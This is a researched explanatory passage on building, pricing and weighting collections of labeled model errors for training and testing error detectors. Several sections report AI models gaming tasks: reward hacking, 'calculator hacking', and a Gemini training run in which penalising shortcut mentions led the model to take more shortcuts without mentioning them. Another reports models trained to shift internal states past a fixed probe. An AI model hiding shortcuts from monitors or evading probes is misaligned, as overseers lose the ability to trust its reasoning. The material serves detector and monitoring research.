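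A majority label hides such a split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes models that classified Arabic comments as sexist or not, a task three annotators also did for each comment. When the annotators disagreed, the models contradicted the majority 30% to 45% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator would do so a third of the time, because one of the three always dissents. Many of these "errors" therefore match the dissenting annotator's label. Disagreement doesn't explain all the errors, though, since one model also called many comments sexist that all three annotators had labeled not sexist.

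Keeping every judgment preserves this information but doesn't produce a correct answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares classifiers trained on majority labels, on the proportions of annotators choosing each label, and on each annotator's labels separately. None of the alternatives to majority labels improved accuracy on the disputed posts. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, did improve, and one model became suitably uncertain about those posts.

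Annotators can also disagree because the categories are too fine. Philippov and colleagues' lexicographers agreed only moderately on the difficult items (a kappa of 0.54), but agreement and model accuracy both rose when the researchers merged closely related dictionary meanings. For labeled errors, this could mean recording that a solution contains a mistake without requiring annotators to identify the exact step.

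The best rule for handling disagreement between experts depends on how the labels will be used. To collect negative examples for training, a developer can keep the outputs that experts agree are wrong and adjudicate those that only one flagged, since a vote alone would discard many real errors. When testing a detector, it makes sense to report results on agreed and disputed outputs separately, so that the detector isn't simply marked wrong for agreeing with one of the experts. Both uses require the experts' original judgments, such as those Philippov and colleagues released with their corrected labels, because a developer can't recover the disagreements from a majority label.

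## What a usable error costs and how sources are mixed

When an expert looks for errors in ordinary output, the developer pays for every answer the expert reads, including the correct ones. Let c be the price of reviewing one output, b the base rate and r the reviewer's recall. Reviewing n outputs costs n × c and yields n × b × r errors, so

cost per found error = c / (b × r)

At $50 per output and 80% recall, the cost is:

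| Outputs that are wrong | Outputs read per error found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.25 | about $310 |
| 2% | 62.5 | about $3,100 |
| 0.2% | 625 | about $31,000 |

When a model makes a tenth as many mistakes, finding each one costs ten times as much. Lower recall raises the cost in the same way. At $50 per review, a 2% base rate and the 17% recall of a typical first reader in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, each error found would cost nearly $15,000. Giving every flagged output a second $50 review adds much less, about $80 per error found at the same base rate if the first reviewer catches 80% of errors and also flags 1% of correct outputs.

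A price of $50 is realistic for code. The contractors who worked with McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique, which would cost $50 at $60 an hour. Specialists charge far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of labeling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour. At $500 an hour, fifty minutes of labeling costs $417, and finding one error at a 2% base rate costs about $26,000.

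Provoked errors also take more work to collect as models improve. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes two projects in which crowdworkers tried to fool language models. In one, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded in the later rounds. In the other, valid examples took longer to write against stronger models. The work needed to produce a constructed error doesn't depend on the model's error rate, which is a large part of the appeal of using constructed errors.

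### Filtering before review

A developer can run a cheap filter over all the outputs and pay experts to read only the ones it flags. The filter's precision then replaces the base rate in the formula. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and the filter has 90% recall and flags 5% of correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 correct ones. Reviewing those 67 costs $3,350 and finds 14.4 errors on average, or about $230 per error. If the filter costs one cent per output, it adds less than a dollar per error.

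Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would have cost $50,000 and found 16 errors, so the filter seems to miss few errors, but those it misses may all be of one kind. If the filter can't detect misread questions, the collection will contain none, however many outputs the developer runs through it, and a detector trained on that collection will probably miss them too. To find the missing errors, experts must read some outputs that the filter passed. Only 2 of those 933 outputs are wrong, so each error found among them costs about $29,000.

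Real filters are often worse than this one. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. It treats 2% as a realistic share of false citations at a conference, so someone checking citations at random would need to check 50 on average to find a false one. The last column shows how many flagged citations a reviewer would check for each false one.

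| Checker | False citations caught | Correct citations flagged | Flags per false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 39 |

Gemini's flags take the least work to review, but it misses more than half of the false citations. Claude finds more, but each additional one takes about 13 extra checks. Nearly all the models did worst on titles that differed from a real paper's by a word or two and on author lists taken from a different paper, so a collection built with these filters would contain too few of both. Most of the false citations in the test were constructed, so the rates may differ for naturally occurring ones.

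Two filters in sequence did better. A program first looked up each citation in databases, and a language model then examined only the entries the program couldn't decide. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the pair caught 99.0% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of correct ones, which would mean about three flags per false citation. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed the lookup program alongside the test.

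OpenAI's CriticGPT also worked as a filter for finding missed problems in "flawless" answers. At $50 a review and the confirmation rates given earlier (24% with its flags, 6% without), each confirmed problem costs about $210 with the flags and $830 without. McAleese and colleagues saved more by first reviewing the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highest, since those critiques were more likely to identify a real problem.

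Other filters select cases where a model is uncertain. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) starts with a partly trained step-by-step grader and more than a million unlabeled examples. A strong reasoning model labels only the examples the grader is least certain about. The resulting grader scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Alibaba's released detector. Its labeling cost was an estimated 6% of that of earlier work.

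He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to improve labeling instructions. Six models labeled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and experts labeled some of the remarks the models disagreed on most and explained their choices. A language model then turned the explanations into general rules. Models following these rules matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they followed instructions that experts had revised over six months. The new rules took only a few additional hours of expert work.

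Both methods tend to miss the self-consistent and shared errors described earlier, because no one reviews cases where the grader's confidence is high or all six models agree.

### What the published prices measure

Some of the lowest published prices come from projects that labeled text written by people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labeling opinions about particular aspects of a subject, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares ways of labeling hate speech in TikTok comments. For constructed errors, *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast a language model could plant bugs in hardware designs.

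| Work | Reported price or speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One example labeled by three crowdworkers | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| One example labeled by a model | $0.0025 (self-hosted) to $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| One hate-speech label from a person | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
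| One hate-speech label from GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Planted hardware bugs that pass all checks | 4.1 an hour, or 17.7 with designs in parallel | Jasper and colleagues |

The first four rows give the price of a label, which is the same whether the example is right or wrong. If 2% of examples contain errors and labelers catch 80% of those, at $0.083 per label each error found costs $5.19. That would still be cheap, but crowdworkers are unlikely to recognize 80% of the errors in a medical answer or a long program.

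The last row counts finished errors, and most of the time goes into checking them. Writing a bug takes about 16 seconds, while running the tests takes 6.4 minutes. About 56% of the bugs pass the checks on the first attempt. Jasper and colleagues estimate that the parallel version is more than five times as fast as an expert planting bugs by hand. But the count includes only bugs that existing tests catch. Out of 1,000 individual edits, 104 compiled and failed no tests.

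A source with a low price per error can still have a high price per improvement. The bugs inserted on purpose in BugPilot brought Qwen3-32B no average gain, so training on them would have been a poor use of time even if they were free. Wallace and colleagues' adversarial examples were worth their higher price. A developer can compare sources by spending the same amount on each, training a detector on each collection, and testing all the detectors on found errors. Few of the studies above report both the money spent and the improvement on such a test.

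Experts also spend time checking automatic judges. Unell and colleagues reduced this time by choosing more carefully which outputs the experts score. They drew 20 random subsets of the outputs and measured how well the judge agreed with other models on each. They then had experts score the subset where that agreement was closest to its value on the full set. This method needed 32.5% fewer expert scores than random selection to reach the same accuracy and saved up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. It makes measuring a judge's reliability cheaper but doesn't help a developer find rare errors.

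### Precision when errors are rare

A detector can have far lower precision in use than in testing, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The table shows results for a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on 10,000 outputs.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
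| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

Many test sets resemble the first row, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. If one output in 200 is wrong in use, as in the last row, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at that error rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Measuring such a low rate requires many correct outputs, since 200 would produce only about one false alarm.

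Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data. Their detector used sudden price moves in stock-index futures to identify economic announcements, which they checked against official calendars. Its precision was 100% when every date tested had an announcement, 91% when 82% of dates did, and 18% when about 10% did. Someone who had tested it only on the first two sets of dates might have expected about 95% on the third.

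A developer who labels every flagged output an error without human review risks the same result. Huang and colleagues point out that falsely accepted items tend to look like real ones, because they passed the same rule. The false labels are therefore not purely random noise, and a new detector trained on such a collection could learn the old detector's mistakes.

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which correct outputs the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of a model. When 2% of runs were attacks, one detector had a precision of 11.7% if the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were harmless but easily mistaken for attacks. A test set therefore needs realistic correct outputs as well as realistic errors.

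The test set does not need a realistic base rate, however. A developer can measure recall on the errors and the false-alarm rate on the correct outputs, then calculate precision for any base rate. This is better than discarding errors until they are as rare as they are in actual use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, discarding examples made the margin of error 2.46 times as wide.

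### Detectors that copy their training data's error rate

The base rate matters in training too, because a detector can carry the error rate of its training data over to other data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six human-annotated collections of hallucinations, 6,461 examples in all, and compared seven detection methods on them. A detector trained on RAGTruth, whose summaries contain few hallucinated passages, marked few passages in other collections, even where hallucinations were common. The PsiloQA detector, trained on answers of which 96% contained a hallucination, marked too many passages where hallucinations were rare.

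The scores below are average F1 for marking the right passages.

| Test material | Share of words hallucinated | RAGTruth detector | PsiloQA detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3.0% | 0.835 | 0.053 |
| RAGTruth, questions with a source text | 4.1% | 0.865 | 0.072 |
| Mu-SHROOM, general questions | 32.6% | 0.435 | 0.556 |
| Zhou, summaries | 46.6% | 0.357 | 0.547 |

Each detector does better where the error rate is closer to that of its training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error rate, because the two detectors also use different models and the RAGTruth detector has an advantage on material like its own training set. A third detector, LettuceDetect, was trained on the same RAGTruth data but scored 0.559 on Zhou, so the training data did not fully determine the result. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers only prompted, had the most even scores across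 tasks.

If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct the detector's estimates with Bayes' rule:

odds in use = detector's odds × [b(use) / (1 − b(use))] / [b(training) / (1 − b(training))]

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs gives an output a 90% chance of being wrong, which is odds of 9 to 1. If 2% of outputs are wrong in use, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.18, which is a 16% chance. The correction assumes that each kind of error makes up the same share of errors in use as in training. Huang and Lane warn that balancing right and wrong examples is not enough, and recommend including rare kinds of error while keeping track of the rates expected in use.

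### Combining sources

Inverse probability weighting, in which each example's weight is one divided by its selection rate, also works for combined sources. In the earlier example, the model made 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers, and user reports were the only source. Suppose the developer also audits a random tenth of the answers, and the auditors notice 90% of the obvious errors, 60% of the subtle ones and 30% of those invisible to users. If reports and audits are independent, at least one of them catches an error with probability 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are their selection rates.

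| Kind of error | Errors made | Rate, reports | Rate, audit | Rate, either | Expected examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 600 | 10% | 9% | 18.1% | 108.6 | 5.5 |
| Subtle | 300 | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| Invisible to users | 100 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3 | 33.3 |

Multiplying the examples by their weights recovers the totals of 600, 300 and 100. The audit makes this possible by giving the invisible errors some chance of being selected, though the estimate for them rests on about three examples. Because the weights are unequal, these 131 examples give an average about as precise as 89 equally weighted ones would, by the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw².

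Constructed errors have no selection rate, so each is weighted by its kind's share of real errors divided by that kind's share of the collection. In the earlier invented example of planted bugs, misread tasks made up 60% of real bugs but 10% of planted ones, so each gets a weight of 6. Wrong library calls get a weight of 1, and off-by-one limits get 1/6. With these weights, the detector's measured recall falls from 78% to its true value of 48%.

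Now suppose the planted collection contains no misread tasks. The developer can still weight the other two kinds of error correctly against each other, but the measured recall will be 75%, and no weighting can bring it down to 48% because there are no misread tasks to weight. Weighting also can't correct differences within a kind of error.

It is sensible to estimate the proportion of each type of error with a random audit and get most of the examples from cheaper sources. If the audit finds errors in which a model misread the task, the developer can ask a model to write more of them. The proportions matter most in testing. In training, a detector may need to see a rare error much more often than it occurs in practice, as in the first phase of training for He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev's bug detectors.

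### Stretching a few real examples

Sometimes a developer has only a handful of real examples of a serious error. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, work with one to ten examples of a rare class. The research organization FAR.AI first released the study in September 2025. The study calls the rare class "positive", and it corresponds to the labeled errors here. The rare class was spam email in one task and dishonest answers that a model gave under pressure in the other.

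Even with only one to ten spam emails, adding 1,750 ordinary emails to the training set worked better than using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. For the five best probes, the extra ordinary emails raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points. The average gain was only 1.5 points with 50 to 150 spam emails. The extra emails slightly reduced the share caught on text-message spam, which the probes had not trained on.

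Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. Adding one variant for each real email raised the share of spam caught by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. If the same held for errors at $3,100 each, ten variants costing a few cents could replace $31,000 of review. But when the variants brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real emails, the probes generally did worse, especially if they had started with very few real emails. The researchers suspect the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's writing style, and they found that some variants were very similar to one another.

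The best amount depended on the detector, and one type of probe kept improving even at 20 times. The researchers tested variants only on spam, which is familiar to any language model. They caution that a model may struggle to write varied examples of a failure at the edge of its own abilities.

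## Whether errors from today's models stay representative

A developer who has paid for a collection of labeled errors will want to use it on the next model too. A new model's errors can differ from the old one's in three ways, and weighting fully corrects only one of them.

Known types of error can become more or less common in newer models. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models write code for the right version of a software library. Over successive GPT models, both made-up calls and calls from the wrong version became less common, but made-up calls declined more sharply. If an old model made 60 made-up calls and 40 wrong-version calls in some set of programs, and a new model made 15 and 30, the share of errors that were made-up calls would fall from 60% to 33%. Weighting the old model's made-up calls by 0.56 and its wrong-version calls by 1.67 would make its errors match the new proportions.

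The same error can also take a new form. A model that cheats on a programming task may discuss how it cheats in its written reasoning, and a later version may cheat without mentioning it. Weighting helps only if the old collection has some examples of the new form and the developer can tell them apart from the rest.

Finally, new kinds of error appear. "Calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, so collections from OpenAI's earlier models contain no examples of it. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes that there have been many public examples since late 2024 of reasoning models exploiting flaws in how a task was specified. If a collection lacks such examples, the developer has none to weight.

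In symbols, the chance that a randomly chosen error is the text x is

Σ p(e) × p(x | e)

where p(e) is the share of errors of kind e, and p(x | e) is the chance that an error of that kind is x. A change in frequency alters p(e), which weights can correct. A change in form alters p(x | e), and a new kind adds a term that used to be zero.

A developer can use a small labeled sample from the new model to estimate how much of a drop in recall weighting can explain. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the old model's made-up calls and 65% of its outdated ones, for an overall recall of 80%. With the new model's proportions, the same two rates would give 73%. If the measured recall on the new model is 60%, the change in proportions accounts for 7 of the 20 lost percentage points. The other 13 come from new forms of these errors, new kinds of error or chance, and the developer needs new examples to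 recover them.

### Summary checkers and yesterday's summarizers

This problem appeared early in research on automatic summaries. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) pooled nine collections of human judgments on whether a model's summary agreed with the news article. They split the combined collection, AggreFact, by type of summarizer. The articles came from two datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, and XSum's summaries reword the article more freely than CNN/DM's.

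| Summarizers | Examples | CNN/DM summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | Pointer-Generator, BottomUp | 4,463 | 930 |
| Early Transformers | BERTSum, GPT-2 | 650 | 923 |
| Best at the time | BART, PEGASUS, T5 | 1,018 | 1,335 |

Older models generated 73% of the CNN/DM summaries and often made obvious errors, such as repetition, that newer summarizers no longer made. A checker could therefore score well on the whole set mainly by catching those errors.

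Tang and colleagues ran nine checkers on each group, including four ways of prompting ChatGPT. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50. The CNN/DM scores for six of the nine appear below.

| Checker | Older models | Early Transformers | Best at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
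| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

All nine methods did worse on summaries from the best summarizers than on those from older ones. The average drop was about 10 points for the five purpose-built checkers and 16 for the ChatGPT prompts. QAFactEval fell from first place to fifth. Its average score across the three groups of summaries, weighted by the number of test summaries in each, is about 76, which is 14 points higher than its score on current summaries alone.

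Some of QAFactEval's drop may come from how the researchers chose its cutoff, the score below which a summary counts as unfaithful. They set a separate cutoff for each of the nine collections. With a single cutoff for all the newest CNN/DM summaries, QAFactEval scored 67.8, still far below 80.3.

There was no such decline on XSum. QAFactEval scored 65.9 on the best summarizers and 60.5 on the older ones, and the ChatGPT prompts did best on the early Transformers, so newer errors are not always harder to catch. Tang and colleagues still recommend testing checkers on summaries from the best current models, because users will encounter those models' errors.

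The researchers also found that the mix of error types changed over time, but it differed even between collections of annotated summaries from the same summarizers. One hundred summaries appeared in two collections with contradictory labels. A developer who compares an old collection with a new one may therefore mistake a change of annotators for a change in the errors.

Better checkers can also reveal that old labels are wrong. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) examined AggreFact summaries where GPT-4 disagreed with the label. They estimated that more than 7% of the benchmark's samples were mislabeled because annotators had missed real inconsistencies. A perfect checker would be marked wrong on those samples.

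### Moving a detector to another model

All the checkers in AggreFact read text. Many recent detectors instead read a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word or part of a word. In a pilot experiment in *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a detector works on a model it was not trained on. For each of five pairs of models, they trained a small network to recognize hallucinations from one model's internal states and ran it on the other's. The table reports AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong output as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 for guessing).

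| What the detector reads | AUROC on an unseen model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw internal states | 0.47–0.52 | Deng and colleagues |
| Internal states, combined by their distances from each other | 0.62–0.67 | Deng and colleagues |
| Variation in meaning among sampled answers | about 0.75 | Deng and colleagues |
| The text, its source document and outside models' scores | 0.81 | Itkin |

Raw internal states fail because the numbers mean different things in different models. A high value in one position might go with doubtful names in one model and with French text in another. For each of 5,000 questions with answers, Deng and colleagues listed the ten others with the most similar internal states. Two models' lists shared only 3% to 11% of their entries. The overlap rose to between 17% and 30% when the researchers combined the states according to their distances from each other, which depend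 less on each model's numbering than the raw values do.

Sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings vary requires no training, so it can't overfit to one model's errors. But it misses errors that a model repeats in every sample.

The last row comes from *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026). Its detector describes each word by 33 numbers, including whether the word occurs in the source document, whether a separate model classifies the sentence as contradicting the source, and how unlikely the word is under a small outside model. It doesn't use the internal states of the model that generated the text. A network then processes the numbers in word order, because hallucinated words tend to come in runs.

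Itkin trained the detector on text from five models, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this so that each model was left out once. The average AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when the training data included all six, a relative loss of 3.8%. GPT-4's errors were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.781. Most of what the detector learned still applied to the model left out, because a wrong number in a summary conflicts with the source document whichever model wrote it.

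This is limited evidence about future models because the six models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) all date from about the same time. When Itkin left out one size of Llama 2, the other two remained in the training data. Errors from better models may be harder to catch, since the detector scored lower on GPT-4, the strongest of the six, but one model can't establish a trend. The detector also transferred less well to a different dataset, where 53% of the words were hallucinated instead of 5.6%.

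Other text-based detectors show a similar pattern. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical answers. It also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Detectors that read a model's internal states can still transfer to other models. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) compares two detectors that look for wrong steps in a model's reasoning, called the student and the teacher. On models other than the one used in training, the student scored between 0.33 and 0.59, while the teacher stayed above 0.90. Transfer evidently depends on a detector's design as well as the kind of data it reads.

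### Older and newer models in the same family

A successor often starts from its predecessor's weights, so the two models' internal states should be more alike than those of unrelated models. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes that recognize harmful requests. The study trained a probe on each of four base models from the Qwen and Llama families and applied it unchanged to two successors: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of requests and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

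Such a probe scores a text by how far the model's internal state lies along one direction. In the successor models, the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so even after the largest turn, the old direction still points mostly the same way as the new one. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, with a cosine near zero.

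These probes had an easier task than an error detector would, because the requests stayed the same when the model changed. A new model's errors differ from the old one's in both their text and the internal states that accompany them.

A probe can also fail seriously while its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks errors above correct outputs. Suppose a probe gives correct outputs an average score of 0 and errors an average of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and flags everything above 1.64. It raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs. If an update raises every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If 2% of outputs are errors, precision falls from 27% to 7%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this situation, keeping both a probe and its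 cutoff fixed while the underlying model changes. A developer can easily reset the cutoff, because measuring the false-alarm rate requires only correct outputs from the new model.

Transfer also depends on the models' abilities. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes use how an internal state compares with those of a set of reference texts. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and applied to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.948 on exam questions, almost as high as a probe trained on the larger model (0.960). Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. But even the smaller model's own probe scored only 0.682, so its internal states may have contained little for a probe to detect.

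*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes to predict, during a model's training, how well it will do on test questions. A probe of the model's representations after 200,000 training steps still scored about 0.75 on the finished model. The score of another probe, built with LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to a model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when the probe was applied to later stages of training.

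A detector of hallucinations in image descriptions could keep its score through several generations of models by relying on word position, without using the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's position in the description was by itself a competitive predictor of whether the word was hallucinated. Several detectors depended on position and responded too little to the image. Newer Qwen and InternVL models showed much the same pattern.

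None of these experiments trains a detector on one released model's errors and tests it on the next model's errors. They suggest that a probe can still work after moderate changes to a model's weights, but they don't show how much recall it loses when the errors themselves change.

### When training changes the errors

Errors change between model generations partly because the developer trains against negative examples. This training makes the penalized outputs less likely and shifts probability to outputs the penalty did not cover, including other versions of the same error.

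Google saw this in a training run that it described in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

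Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with those the model didn't mention rising from 11 to 46 and those it discussed openly falling from 89 to 80. This 10% drop is far smaller than the drop in vocabulary, so the model may also have begun to describe its shortcuts in other words.

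Penalizing the shortcuts that a model mentions in its reasoning can raise the share of shortcuts it takes silently, even if silence is never rewarded. Suppose that out of 100 solutions, 80 are honest, 18 take a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, and 2 take one silently. If a penalty cuts the probability of the mentioned shortcuts by three-quarters, the proportions become 80 to 4.5 to 2. Shortcuts become rarer overall, but the silent share of them rises from 10% to 31%.

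The calculation does not explain why shortcuts became more common in Google's run. They may have increased because they still earned a reward for passing tests. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The quoted passage gives no such comparison for the rise in shortcuts, so the penalty may not have caused it.

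This changes the form of the errors that a labeled collection needs to cover. An annotator who finds shortcuts by reading the reasoning could have caught 89% of them at the start of the run but only 64% at the end. In principle, the developer could weight the early silent shortcuts by 3.25 (36.4 / 11.2) to match their share at the end. That would work only if someone had found those shortcuts by examining the solutions, and if the late silent shortcuts resembled the early ones.

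Training a model against a detector can make the detector outdated. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model to avoid triggering a fixed probe shifted the model's internal states to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The shift was visible within the first five training steps. Harmful content stayed detectable when the researchers updated the probe after each step or replaced it with a newly trained one.

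### Why preference pairs can use older models' errors

Weak models' mistakes can still help train a stronger one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The standard way to train it further uses responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o's judgments. They instead used pairs of responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with the 3-billion-parameter model's response as the chosen one and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as the rejected one. Nobody checked which response was better, and the 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the model being trained. On 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched Tülu 3, which was trained the standard way.

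A smaller experiment separates the effect of the pairs from the effect of the texts. The researchers removed the responses from stronger models from a public preference dataset and trained two Llama models on the rest.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Preferring the chosen to the rejected responses | 59.0 | 64.5 |

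Training the models to imitate the text lowered their performance toward the text's level, while training on the pairs improved it slightly. In another experiment, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B model in the same family raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reversed pairs lowered the score to 63.2.

The formula for ideal preference training, given near the start, shows why this can work. Suppose 20% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones are wrong, and "right" and "wrong" are the only possible outputs. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, and that of a right one by 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. After normalization, a model that was wrong 10% of the time would be wrong 4% of the time. Imitating the chosen responses would instead push its error rate toward 20%, and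 swapping the chosen and rejected responses would raise it to 23%. Actual gains are much smaller, partly because a strong model's remaining errors are not the ones that separate two weak models.

The pairs therefore have to differ in a useful direction, because a model can follow the difference very literally. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model went from writing about six headings to writing 81, turning nearly every word into a heading.

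They also found that once the chosen response meets a low standard of quality, the size of the difference matters most. This partly conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. The experiments used different models and data, and neither result settles which finding would hold for a current leading model.

A detector has to meet a different requirement. Return to the pencil sum, where the right answer is 41, and take two answers from old models:

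- Chosen: 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 42.
- Rejected: 3 × 12 = 38, and 38 + 5 = 44.

Both answers are wrong, and both add one too many at the end. Only the rejected one multiplies wrongly, so the pair favors correct multiplication and could still help a newer model that sometimes multiplies badly. Suppose instead that the newer model never makes either error but sometimes reads "five loose ones" as five more boxes. A detector trained on the old answers has only had examples of bad arithmetic, and the new answer, 8 × 12 = 96, contains none. The detector needs examples of misread questions to catch that error. The old pair doesn't correct the misreading either, since neither response contains it.

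### Refreshing and retiring negatives

The most direct remedy is to collect new errors from each model. This covers changes in the frequency, form and kind of errors, as far as the chosen sources can supply them, but it gets more expensive as models improve and errors become rarer. Attackers can collect new errors over many rounds, with the model updated between rounds. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, this worked well on a narrow set of paragraphs.

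Errors can also be constructed at lower cost. Laban and colleagues had annotators verify a few summaries carefully, generated many edited versions, and asked annotators only whether each edit had introduced an inconsistency. They estimate that this cost a twentieth as much per sample as earlier benchmarks, and annotator agreement was high. The method makes it easy to replace an outdated test, but the edits may not resemble a new model's errors. The metric QAFactEval scored 93.6 on a small set made up mostly of errors generated by rules, but 61.6 on summaries from the best summarizers in AggreFact.

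Another option is to keep the old prompts, including conversation openings, and sample new answers from the current model. This on-policy sampling captures its current errors, and it matters most for detectors that read internal states. *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe trained on data not specific to any model was worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations than one trained on that model's data. On-policy sampling may also matter for self-correction, since the models in Wu and colleagues' injection experiment recognized planted errors far better than their own.

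The answers still need labels, and the prompts still reflect how they were originally chosen. If the developer kept only the prompts on which an earlier model failed, the developer will learn little from them about where the new model fails and the old one did not. A random sample of recent prompts avoids this selection problem.

Old examples can distort both training and testing if they keep their full weight. AggreFact's pooled scores would have been less misleading if the older summarizers had counted for less. A developer can use a labeled sample from the current model to lower the weight of each kind of error as it becomes rarer. If a kind does not appear among 300 randomly sampled errors, it probably makes up less than 1% of them overall (the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3 / 300), and a test meant to predict performance on the current model can give it almost no weight.

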